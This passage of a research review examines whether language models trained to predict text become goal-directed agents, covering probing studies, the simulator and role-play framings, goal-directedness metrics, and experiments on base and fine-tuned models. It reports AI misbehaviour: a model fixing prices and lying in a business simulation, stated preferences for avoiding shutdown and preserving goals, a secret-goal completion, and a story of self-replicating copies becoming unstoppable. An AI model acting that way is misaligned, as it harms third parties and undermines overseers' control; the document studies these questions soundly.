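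They attribute the strange map to the network sometimes losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, another one can interfere with it. Detours cause this by putting the taxi in situations that were rare in training, such as being far from its destination after a long ride. Strengthening the correct signal raised the success rate in the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%, so losing track of the position explains some of the failures, but probably not all of them.

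The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Beckmann and colleagues have a good case that the random-walk network's bad routes came from poor use of a good map, but they confirmed that the network trained on shortest routes had a poor map. They could accurately identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations. Near-perfect predictions therefore don't guarantee a good internal model, and whether a network develops one depends heavily on the variety of its training data. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed them.

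A network may also learn shortcuts before it learns a more accurate model. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Vafa and others, which found that sequence models tend to group together situations that allow the same next moves. The random-walk network did this too. Early in training, it could predict legal turns but couldn't yet reliably tell individual intersections apart, so if training had stopped then, it would have learned little more than the shortcut. It kept the grouping after it learned the finer distinctions.

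### A compass without a traveller

Unusually, the taxi networks have something close to an explicit representation of a goal. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk network's activations encode the direction from the current intersection to the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi headed that way. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

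This is good evidence that a predictor can represent a goal and use it, but the network didn't have to infer the goal, because the destination comes first in every route description. The routes were also random walks, so nothing was pursuing a goal when they were generated. Knowing where a random walk will end still makes moves in that direction more likely, so representing the direction helps to predict them. Even a clear goal representation inside a predictor therefore doesn't show that the source of the text was pursuing that goal.

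### Beliefs and intentions in text

To test the argument on something closer to writing, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed another set, and the third believed all of them, including the contradictions. He trained an LSTM on 10,000 short articles without labelling which kind of author wrote each one. By the fifth token of a new article, a linear probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in its average internal state for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

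This matches the arithmetic for the yes-or-no writers. The network represented the author because nearly every token depended on who the author was. Andreas points out that the network as a whole had no coherent beliefs about this toy world, since its sampled articles contradicted each other.

He also reviews three studies of natural language. In 2017 Radford and others trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the training data included no ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Reviewers intend to praise or criticise, so the unit represents a simple intention.

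The second study, by Belinda Li and others in 2021, looked at stories and laboratory instructions. Linear probes could read facts from the models' activations, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited the activations to make a beaker empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats this as evidence that the models represent beliefs, but they could equally be representing the beaker's actual state, since what the characters believed was usually true. A story in which someone wrongly thinks the beaker is full would distinguish these two explanations. The models had also learned by reconstructing damaged text, so the result applies to next-token prediction only by analogy.

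The third concerns the desire to tell the truth. Lin and others (2022) wrote questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the questions. A model that represented the writer's wish to be truthful would behave like this, but so would one that had only learned that professorial prose and accurate statements tend to occur together. Lin and others did not probe or edit the model's activations to decide between the two explanations.

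Andreas accepts that these studies reveal representations of only narrow aspects of belief and intention, not general-purpose ones. Some of his own examples of success, such as a story in which one character hides the theft of another's lunch, come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned, so they may not show what next-token prediction alone can do. The same model also wrote "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" and then described how she always made it.

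### What the text leaves out

Most writing has a purpose, although Andreas notes that the training data also include automatically generated text and text written without any particular intention. The more important difficulty is that the words may reveal too little about the purpose. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes how listeners often work out what a speaker means by combining the words with the situation, conventional usage and past experience. A model that receives only the words has much less evidence of what the writer meant.

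A satisfied customer and a paid reviewer might both praise a kettle. If the paid reviewer is good at the job, the two reviews have the same probabilities at every token, and a predictor gains nothing by representing the difference between the writers. A sentiment unit like the one Radford found would be active for both reviews. The predictor can lower its loss by representing that the writer is expressing approval, but not by also representing why.

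Non-identifiability applies to writers as well as networks, because goals that always lead to the same text are equivalent for prediction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) examines the more general question of when next-token prediction can uniquely recover the hidden concepts behind a text. Its analysis allows recovery only up to a class of equivalent solutions and depends on assumptions about how concepts and tokens are related. Nobody has shown that ordinary web text satisfies such assumptions for goals.

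Many differences in purpose eventually show up, however. The paid reviewer may post fifty similar reviews, or a news story may expose the scheme. Modelling motives is therefore more useful for predicting long documents, or collections of documents by the same person, than for predicting isolated messages. Andreas suggests that even a small number of documents labelled with their authors' beliefs and goals might help a model learn the right distinctions.

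### Representing a goal without searching for a way to reach it

Even a predictor that accurately represents a writer's goal needn't work out how to achieve it. Suppose a character in a novel wants revenge. A model could predict that she will write an anonymous letter by comparing many possible schemes and selecting the one that would hurt her enemy most. It could also make this prediction from the pattern that characters who want revenge often write such letters. Both methods use a representation of her goal, but only the first involves the kind of search that would make the model an optimiser.

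Andreas lists search as one of the things that the design of language models makes difficult. Standard planning algorithms often explore a branching tree of possibilities for as long as the problem requires, which a model with a fixed number of layers generally can't do. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but it uses up context that could have described the person whose decisions the model is predicting.

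The goal compass shows how far a network can get without search. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the compass makes turns towards the destination more probable, while the representation of the current intersection makes legal turns more probable. Adding the two effects gives a reasonable next turn without comparing complete routes. The network trained on shortest routes also had a working compass, typically accurate to within about 26 degrees. Yet it never reached its destination in Beckmann and colleagues' detour test, which forced bad turns on it most of the time. It may have been searching a bad map or not searching at all, but in either case it represented its destination and couldn't find another way there.

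## From modelling an agent to acting as one

A network that represents a taxi's destination outputs only probabilities for the next turn. The taxi moves only if someone picks a turn from those probabilities and drives it. Similarly, when a model has inferred a character's goals, its prediction of what the character would do becomes an action only when a computer samples from it and the sampled text has effects.

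Suppose a base model is given the log of an engineer repairing a server and assigns a probability of 70% to the command that restarts it. A person can read that number as a forecast of what the engineer would type. If a program instead samples a command and runs it, the server will probably restart, even though the network does the same computation in both cases.

Let $h_t$ be the text so far, $a_t$ what the character does next and $o_t$ what happens as a result. A model that writes a story supplies both the actions and the results:

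$$\prod_t p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;p_\theta(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

When the text controls a tool, the results come from outside:

$$\prod_t p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;P_{\text{world}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

A burglar in a story may guess the combination of a safe because burglars in stories often do. A real safe stays shut.

Sampling can also lead a model to treat its own guesses as evidence. A password typed by a human engineer is good evidence that the engineer knows it. A model may sample a password as a guess, but at the next step it processes that password like any other text. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes a similar problem, in which characters known for their honesty write reviews of films that don't exist, although an honest person would admit to not having heard of them. In human writing, people who start a review have usually seen the film, so the most likely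 continuation is a review.

### The rule and the characters

In an influential 2022 essay, "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling a network trained on prediction a simulator. On this view, the network is a rule for extending text, much as the laws of physics are a rule for how a situation develops. The rule generates everything the text describes, including characters, forests and weather. The same laws of physics govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, and the failure isn't evidence of a limit in those laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from one character doesn't show that the network couldn't write a right answer for another.

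The essay also introduced the prediction orthogonality thesis. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restates it as the claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective with any degree of skill. The thesis follows from an older one, that an agent can combine any goal with any level of intelligence, together with the assumption that such agents are predictable.

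The thesis that a predictor can write any agent needs qualifying for real networks. A network can't make a character play better chess than it can compute itself, and it must have learned from its training text how such a character would behave. It can much more easily play below its ability, as Karvonen's chess network did when he altered its activations. The thesis also covers only which agents a predictor can write, and how often it writes a ruthless or a kind one depends on the prompt and the training text.

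The distinction between rule and character applies well when one network writes both sides of a chess game. The network favours moves that help White when it is White's turn and moves that hurt White when it is Black's, so each player's wish to win explains only half of the moves.

A network can write everything a character says without pursuing that character's goals. Suppose a villain's plan to poison the king would work nine times out of ten in reality, but villains in novels get away with such plans only one time in twenty. A network that predicts novels well will write the villain's careful preparations and then, most of the time, make the plan fail, perhaps by having a servant switch the cups. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a hero whose enemies harm the hero but help prediction because they suit the structure of the story.

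In a story, a villain's plan to poison someone can fail because the plot has a servant switch the cups. If the villain's text controlled real tools, no servant would intervene for the sake of the plot. The villain might still fail, because the network could write a fatal blunder into the villain's own actions.

### Role play and the actress

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe chat systems in similar terms in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest using everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character a system plays, without applying them literally to the network. They give the example of a game of twenty questions in which the system claims to have thought of an object but hasn't settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

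So a character can be indefinite in a way that a person isn't. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* objects that what people call a simulation corresponds to a distribution over many possible writers rather than to one agent. The predictor of yes-or-no answers also had such a distribution until it had seen a few answers.

Yudkowsky compares the network to an actress, who can play someone's mistakes without sharing them, and concludes that its thinking probably differs from that of the people it predicts. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about this idea, one speaker points out that to predict what drunk people will say, you need their knowledge as well as your own, and that drinking would only make the job harder. The other replies that for safety it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk, as long as she stays in character.

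The actress picture combines two claims, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. The first is that the network computes things the character doesn't. This must be right in many cases, since a network that writes two characters with different secrets needs to keep track of both secrets. The second is that something behind the character has plans of its own and might drop the role. The network's extra knowledge isn't evidence for this, because a rule with no aims would need the same knowledge to write the scene.

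Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a way to distinguish a model that only portrays a character from one that also has aims of its own. If a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may be using the number to send readers a coded message. Only the third explanation involves an aim unrelated to portraying the character. They think the odd mistakes of current chat systems, such as miscounting the letters in a word, fit the first two explanations better.

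A scheming actress would also need somewhere to keep her plans. A Transformer can read the activations it stored at earlier positions, so a plan could persist within one text. To continue the plan in a separate text, the network would have to work it out again from its weights or be given notes from the first text.

### Two standards of agency

People who disagree about whether a model is an agent often apply different tests. One test, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether attributing goals to a system helps predict its behaviour. The other, which Hubinger and colleagues used to define an optimiser, is whether the system searches internally for options that score well on some criterion.

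In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and others turned the first test into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it tends to pursue a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ actions, with $U(a)$ measuring how well action $a$ serves the goal, the score is

$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(a')}}-\log\frac1n\right].$$

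Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a hypothetical agent pursuing the goal favours better actions. A system that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always takes the single best action scores the maximum, $\log n$.

We can apply this to a simplified version of the chess game in which every move is a choice between one option that helps White and one that helps Black, and each player chooses the option that helps their own side 90% of the time.

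| Whose moves | Goal | Score per move (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| White's | White does well | 0.368 |
| Black's | Black does well | 0.368 |
| Both, as one agent | White does well | 0 |
| Both, as one agent | Whoever is moving does well | 0.368 |

By this measure, the players have goals, and the network has no preference about who wins. But in the last row, the network also scores well on an odd goal of its own. The measure can't distinguish one agent with a strange goal from two characters with ordinary ones. In real chess, the two descriptions would predict somewhat different moves, since White makes some moves only to set up a better one later, and a goal limited to the current move would predict those moves badly.

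The score also depends on how the computer samples. Take the model of two chess players that gave the best of ten moves a probability of 55% and the other nine 5% each. For the goal of playing the best move, sampling from these probabilities scores 0.63 nats, while always picking the most likely move scores 2.30. The network and its loss are the same in both cases, so the score measures how goal-directed the network and its sampling rule are together.

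The behavioural test and the search test can disagree in either direction. The taxi network with a goal compass reached its destination on almost all ordinary routes, so attributing a goal to it predicts its turns well and it passes the behavioural test. But it apparently adds up two influences without comparing routes, so it fails the search test. A network that predicted strong chess players by searching for strong moves would contain an optimiser and pass the search test. Over a whole game, though, its moves would favour neither side, so the behavioural test would give zero for the goal of helping either player.

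Search can also happen in the text a model generates. A character may write out several plans, compare their drawbacks and choose one, even if no single pass through the network compares the plans. This counts as internal search only if the text is part of the system, and it seems odd to exclude the text when a chat system keeps its own notes and reads them back.

The behavioural standard is usually enough to forecast what a system will do in familiar conditions, and it's much easier to apply, but it is less reliable when conditions change. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would have scored very well for reaching its destination until someone forced it to take detours. Knowing how it chose its turns would have given some warning that detours would be a problem.

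### Effects that nobody wanted

With tools, a character can pursue a goal through hundreds of steps. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. The goal of making money predicts this behaviour well. The price fixing would raise prices for the rivals' customers whether the goal belonged to a character or to the network.

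*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, argues against taking comfort in the distinction between modelling an agent and acting as one. A user asks a text predictor for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs all the code. The model has no goal of getting paperclips or becoming an agent. The program is just an effective answer to the question, but running it creates an agent, and in the story's worst version its copies organise themselves and become unstoppable.

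The argument works against the view that a system is harmless because its network has no desires. It is weaker as a forecast of what a base model would write. Veedrac's model was fine-tuned to give helpful answers, whereas pretraining rewards the answer that people actually give. For a question about getting paperclips, that answer is the name of a shop. A commenter on the essay also said that agency is clearly not independent of optimisation power on any reasonable definition of the two.

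Desires still affect how hard it is to prevent harm. In the story, the user reads the program and prevents harm simply by not running it. Veedrac accepts that declining would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it.

Where a goal is stored also matters. If a character's goal exists only because of the prompt, changing the prompt removes it. In a long task, the goal may disappear by accident when the instructions drop out of the context. A goal built into the weights could appear under many different prompts and would remain even if the instructions were deleted.

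### How well real networks simulate

Another objection is that "simulator" describes the ideal minimiser of the loss better than it describes any real network. Beth Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that the word adds much to saying that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. She has met people who imagine prompting a model with the start of a session on a real computer and then reading secrets off the simulated screen. For a prompt that isn't in the training data, the closest thing to a correct continuation is whatever would have followed if the prompt had been there. So if someone asks for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, even a very good predictor may give the result that a person would have made up.

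Barnes also expects long generated texts to stop resembling the training data as errors build up. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* adds that a system can be very good at prediction but very bad at generating plausible text. On the star graphs, for example, models predicted most steps correctly when they saw the true earlier ones but usually failed to find the goal on their own.

Commenters on Barnes's post defended the word because they thought it helps stop people treating base models as rational agents with a single goal. They also thought it explains how a next-token predictor could acquire a complicated model of the world and show agentic behaviour. According to a comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, Turner credited the essay with pointing out what earlier speculation had missed, but thought that talk of simulation often creates a false sense of understanding.

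A sensible way to guess how a base model will continue a text is to ask who would have written it and what they would write next. This gives the wrong answer when the real writer had information or abilities that the network lacks, as with the page of products and their prime factors. The physics comparison is less helpful here because a network's capacity limits how well it can simulate a brilliant scientist, whereas the laws of physics have no such limit.

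Barnes also raises a possibility she calls speculative: a model that knew a lot about language models might come to predict text by assuming that the writer is a language model trying to predict its training data accurately. If that assumption improved its predictions, training could build the simulated agent into the network itself, and the rule and the character would no longer be distinct.

### A character with no original

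Most of the characters in these examples have precedents in the training text, which includes many chess players and villains. The helpful AI assistant had no precedent there when developers first asked base models to play it. Marks and colleagues describe an early method from 2021, in which Askell and others gave a model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and had it continue a new one.

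In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that this left the assistant character largely blank. Readers can infer a fictional detective's childhood, habits and opinions, but the prompt gave the assistant good manners and a willingness to help, with little indication of what it was or why it cared. According to one comment on *the void*, its core insight is that developers started from a highly underspecified character, and that what people write about language models then filled in part of it.

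When the text doesn't specify what the character is like, the network fills in whatever is likely. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about taking care not to reveal "my secret goal of", and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote "making paperclips", the standard secret goal of dangerous AIs in discussions and stories. The researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in the model's fine-tuning encouraged that particular goal.

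The rest of that answer was ordinary and helpful. Assuming that the character wanted paperclips would not have helped anyone predict it, so by the behavioural standard the character stated a goal it did not have, at least in that conversation. The statement might have been more worrying if the same text had controlled a factory, because later text tends to stay consistent with earlier text.

Kind (2025) replies in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people are more like this than they care to admit. Improvising actors play many characters with one body, many people change how they speak depending on who they are with, and even speaking "as yourself" means speaking as a character you have chosen. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a person who changes character still gets hungry and tired, and those needs limit which characters last. Next-token training gives a network no obvious equivalent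 of these needs.

Fine-tuning makes the assistant character more definite, and Marks and colleagues ask whether that character is the only source of goals in the system. One view is that the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons, and the opposite view is that it is like a simulation engine, with no aims at all. There are also possibilities between these. A simple mechanism might switch to whichever character keeps the user talking, so that the system pursues engagement even though none of its characters wants it. Or the network might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, without the assistant planning to.

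They acknowledge that their evidence isn't conclusive. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. An agent with its own purposes would presumably show signs of them outside the chat format too.

A coin-toss experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers wrote a message in which a coin toss decides which of two tasks a user gives the assistant. Heads means answering a harmless question about dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, including ones with heads and tails swapped, it strongly favoured the result that led to the task the assistant prefers. The base model usually gave the two results about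 equal odds.

The result of the toss is part of the user's message, so the assistant isn't acting on its preferences in the ordinary way. The character's preferences may have spread to the rest of the text the network writes. But fine-tuning might also have taught the network to avoid words that lead up to a harmful request, which would bias the result without anything preferring one outcome to the other.

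## Goal-directed behaviour in models trained only to predict

Anthropic had already fine-tuned the models that fixed prices and favoured "heads". To find out what prediction contributes on its own, researchers have to test base models, and the answer depends on how much they require before they call behaviour goal-directed. There are roughly three grades of agency:

- **Stated goals.** The model writes or picks an answer that expresses a goal, such as a wish not to be shut down.
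- **Prompted goals.** The model takes steps towards a goal described in the prompt, and changes course when a step fails.
- **Persistent goals.** The model favours the same outcome across unrelated prompts that don't ask for it.

A model can state a goal, or pursue one its prompt elicits, because it is simulating a character with that goal. A goal that persisted across unrelated prompts would be harder to explain this way, because the model simulates different characters in response to different prompts.

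### What base models say they want

The best-known early tests are in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and others (2022). The researchers used a language model to write questions, then counted how often models of different sizes, and with different amounts of training from human feedback, chose the answer that showed a particular tendency. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and more human-feedback training increased the preference for avoiding shutdown. Models with no human-feedback training agreed with a user's stated opinions about as often as models that had it.

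These are stated goals, and the prompt strongly influenced them. It was formatted as a conversation between a "Human" and an "Assistant" and stopped just before the Assistant's choice, so a base model was predicting what a speaker labelled "Assistant" would say. Perez and others thought the agreement was perhaps unsurprising, since people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their views.

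In a later independent run of one of the tests, OpenAI's base model davinci agreed with the user only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. A small change to the end of the prompt raised this to 56.7% but slightly lowered the rate for another OpenAI base model. So the strong agreement in Anthropic's models isn't a general consequence of next-token training.

A base model may also fail to answer the question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how training on survey answers shifts the opinions of three base models. The experiments always began with supervised fine-tuning, because it teaches a model to put an option number where the answer belongs. Without it, a model might favour whichever option comes first. Asking every question in both orders can cancel this bias, but a model that always picks the first option then scores exactly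 50%, which is easy to mistake for a balanced view.

Even a clear preference may disappear when the answer is longer or shorter. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values implied by short and long answers from base and fine-tuned versions of five models, and found that fine-tuning made the values in short and long answers more consistent with each other.

Base models don't seem to have a settled way of describing themselves. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took a direction in the activations of fine-tuned models that corresponds to the assistant character. They steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along it while the models completed self-descriptions whose openings gave no details about the speaker. When steered, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of human, and they mentioned a spiritual or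 religious purpose less often. They conclude that the assistant mostly derives from helpful human characters in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

### Working towards a goal in the prompt

Acting on a goal is a harder test, and until recently researchers doubted they could run it on base models. *APTBench* (2025) called it infeasible to give base models realistic multi-step tasks, and instead turned records of successful agents into multiple-choice and completion questions. A year later, nearly the same team ran the full tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

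The method presents the task as a document to continue. The document starts with a description of a bug in a real software project and a log of the first three steps of an attempt to fix it. Each step consists of a thought, a command and the computer's output. A fine-tuned model wrote these opening steps, and the team checked that they didn't reveal the solution. The base model then writes the next thought and command, a program runs the command and adds the real output to the log, and the process repeats for up to 30 steps. If the base model submits its work without editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, it gets one hint.

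On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, six open base models fixed between 7% and 38% of the bugs per attempt. The best, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, fixed 59% at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% in all eight. The two weakest each fixed more than a fifth at least once, but none in all eight.

Qin and colleagues compared two of the base models with their fine-tuned versions:

| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, fine-tuned | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, fine-tuned |
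|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Declared the work finished | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ended without changing the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The third row is the closest to a measure of agency because it shows whether a model tries something else when an action fails. The base models did so about 30% of the time, half as often as the fine-tuned ones. This comparison is only descriptive, because the fine-tuned models used the ordinary chat set-up and had no opening steps to copy. Still, base models clearly can pursue a prompted goal, though unreliably. A good predictor of engineers' logs should behave this way, because engineers usually try another approach when a test fails.

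The layout of the log strongly affects how many bugs a model fixes. In a smaller test on 100 of the bugs, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B fixed 33% when the log mixed ordinary headings with tags around the commands, and 4% when the whole log was in JSON, a strict data format. MiMo-V2.5 dropped from 42% to 15%. The weights and the goal were the same in both cases, so a base model may fail a test of agency simply because it doesn't keep to an unfamiliar format.

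### Base models that have already met assistants

High scores can mislead too, because developers now include instructions and records of AI agents in the text that base models learn to predict.

Qin and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-parameter model at several points in pretraining. The first stage used general text. The second added questions with answers and examples of following instructions, and raised the share of valid commands from 80% to 97%. But after this stage the model produced a usable change to the code in only 36% of attempts, and fixed 10% of the bugs.

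The third stage added text resembling the records of agents, and success rose to 27%, with usable changes in 64% of attempts. This stage also increased the length of the training texts from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, which may explain part of the gain, because a model trained only on short texts has trouble following long logs.

The 10% figure is therefore better evidence of what models can learn from prediction without examples of AI agents than the 38% figure is, though even the model behind it was trained on instruction data. Older base models were trained on far less assistant text but were also much less capable, so comparing them with newer ones can't separate the effect of assistant text from that of better training in general.

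### Looking for a goal that persists

The coin toss comes closest to a test for persistent goals, because it measures whether the assistant's preference shows up in the user's words. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated it on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Pairing each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones gave 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions to cancel out any bias towards the word "heads" or the task listed first.

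Base models of every size gave the coin's two outcomes roughly equal probability, though the largest Qwen model deviated slightly. Many fine-tuned models did not, including the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave the harmless outcome an average probability of 83%. In OLMo 3.1 32B, that probability was 55% for the base model and 70% after training on preferred and rejected answers.

Ordinary prediction penalises a preference like this. If the coins in a text really are fair, a model that gives one side probability $q$ has an excess loss on the outcome of

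$$-\tfrac12\log\big(4q(1-q)\big).$$

This is 0.005 nats at 55%, 0.087 at 70% and 0.286 at 83%. Pretraining on text with many fair coin flips would push all three probabilities back towards 50%, though the push at 55% would be very weak.

The 55% may also understate the tendency inside the network. Nguyen used a logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if the network ended there. Near the end of OLMo's base network, this gave the harmless outcome about 65%, and the last layers removed most of the difference. This suggests that the base model already represents which task is harmless, perhaps because that often helps to predict what people ask for. It isn't evidence of a suppressed goal, because intermediate layers don't produce the output.

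All 400 prompts had the same form and named the tasks, and the model only had to predict one word. Even a large bias would therefore be weak evidence of a persistent goal, and the base models had almost no bias.

A system that pursues a goal over a long period might also benefit from recognising text that records its own earlier actions. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested for this recognition by measuring how uncertain models were about the next token while reading answers from different models. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B was considerably more certain when reading its own answers than other models' answers to the same questions. The base version showed almost no difference, but it was reading the fine-tuned version's answers, which weren't really its own.

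The OLMo-3 32B models provide a better comparison because each one also read its own text. The base model again showed no difference between its own text and other models', and the gap appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, when asked an open-ended question, fine-tuned models had largely settled on a topic before the first word of the answer, but base models had not. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also cites earlier work in which some fine-tuned models could recognise their own writing out of context, while base models could not.

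None of this rules out persistent goals in base models. A model could pursue a goal without recognising its own writing, for instance if every prompt led it to favour the same outcome. A direct test would use many unrelated documents, such as recipes, letters and server logs, in which one possible next word would help bring about a particular outcome, and check whether the model gives that word a higher probability than its frequency in similar text would justify. None of these studies ran such a test, which would also require guessing which outcome to look for.

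### Changing the text and keeping the objective

If a base model's apparent goals come from the characters in its training text, changing those characters should change the goals. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of admirable AIs to the training text for this reason. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each.

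Four models of the same size trained with the same next-token objective, but on different text. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed documents about AI or sinister non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the main dataset, and repeated other text to fill the gap. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's invented documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

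The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad course of action. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. For 2,671 of the questions, the team had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. It generated none for the rest. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
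|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models had the same objective, so it can't explain why one chose the bad action 51% of the time and another 9%. The difference must come from the text, apart from any random variation between training runs, which the team couldn't measure because it trained each model only once.

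1% of the text could have such a large effect if the rest contains few stories about AIs facing decisions like these. Suppose such stories make up one token in a thousand of ordinary text, and the AI behaves badly in half of them. If another 1% of the text shows AIs behaving well, the share of relevant text in which they behave badly falls from 50% to about 4.5%. A model that predicted the next AI's choice from these frequencies would then rarely predict bad behaviour, while its predictions on everything else stayed the same.

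By the same reasoning, though, adding stories about badly behaved AIs should have raised the share of bad choices to about 95%, but it reached only 51%. A model whose answers didn't depend on the content of the questions would score 50%, because the team presented the options in both orders. So this experiment is good evidence that stories about well-behaved AIs improve a model's stated choices, but much weaker evidence that stories about badly behaved ones worsen them. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they lack clear explanations for several of their results.

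The effect of adding stories of well-behaved AIs survived fine-tuning. The team gave all four models the same supervised examples and preference training, then tested them with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added stories of well-behaved AIs. The model with added stories of badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, so its answers before fine-tuning were a poor guide to which of the two would behave better afterwards.

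These experiments test only stated goals. The models were also trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which reduces the problems caused by the question format but makes them less like models trained only on plain web text. They were too weak to use tools over many steps, so nobody knows whether a model that picks the good action in a multiple-choice question would also take it.

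In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the training documents. Another model wrote the comments according to a list of values. A special marker before each comment signalled the change of speaker, and the model being trained learned to predict the comments with the usual next-token loss. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

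The researchers compared models trained on the comments throughout pretraining with models trained on them only near the end. They tested the models after identical fine-tuning, so the results describe the finished assistants, not the base models. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, early exposure raised scores above those from late exposure by about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 19 points for one with 3 billion that had trained on five times as much text. Late exposure was enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers.

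Tice and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for early exposure. After fine-tuning, a model trained on good examples throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13% of the time, compared with 15% for a model trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end. Perhaps timing matters less when the added documents closely resemble the test.

The benefit in Minder and colleagues' experiments also shrank when the fine-tuning data didn't match the character in the comments. Their early and late models had learned to predict the same set of tokens with the same loss formula. Changing only the order of the text changed which choices the finished assistants made.

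## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

The base models in those experiments learned to predict text supplied to them. In much of the later training, the model writes the text itself, and a score determines which of its responses become more likely. This can change a model's behaviour substantially, but researchers disagree about how much of the resulting behaviour was already present in the base model.

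### From matching text to earning a score

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the usual next-token loss, but on prompts $x$ with good responses $y$:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{examples}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

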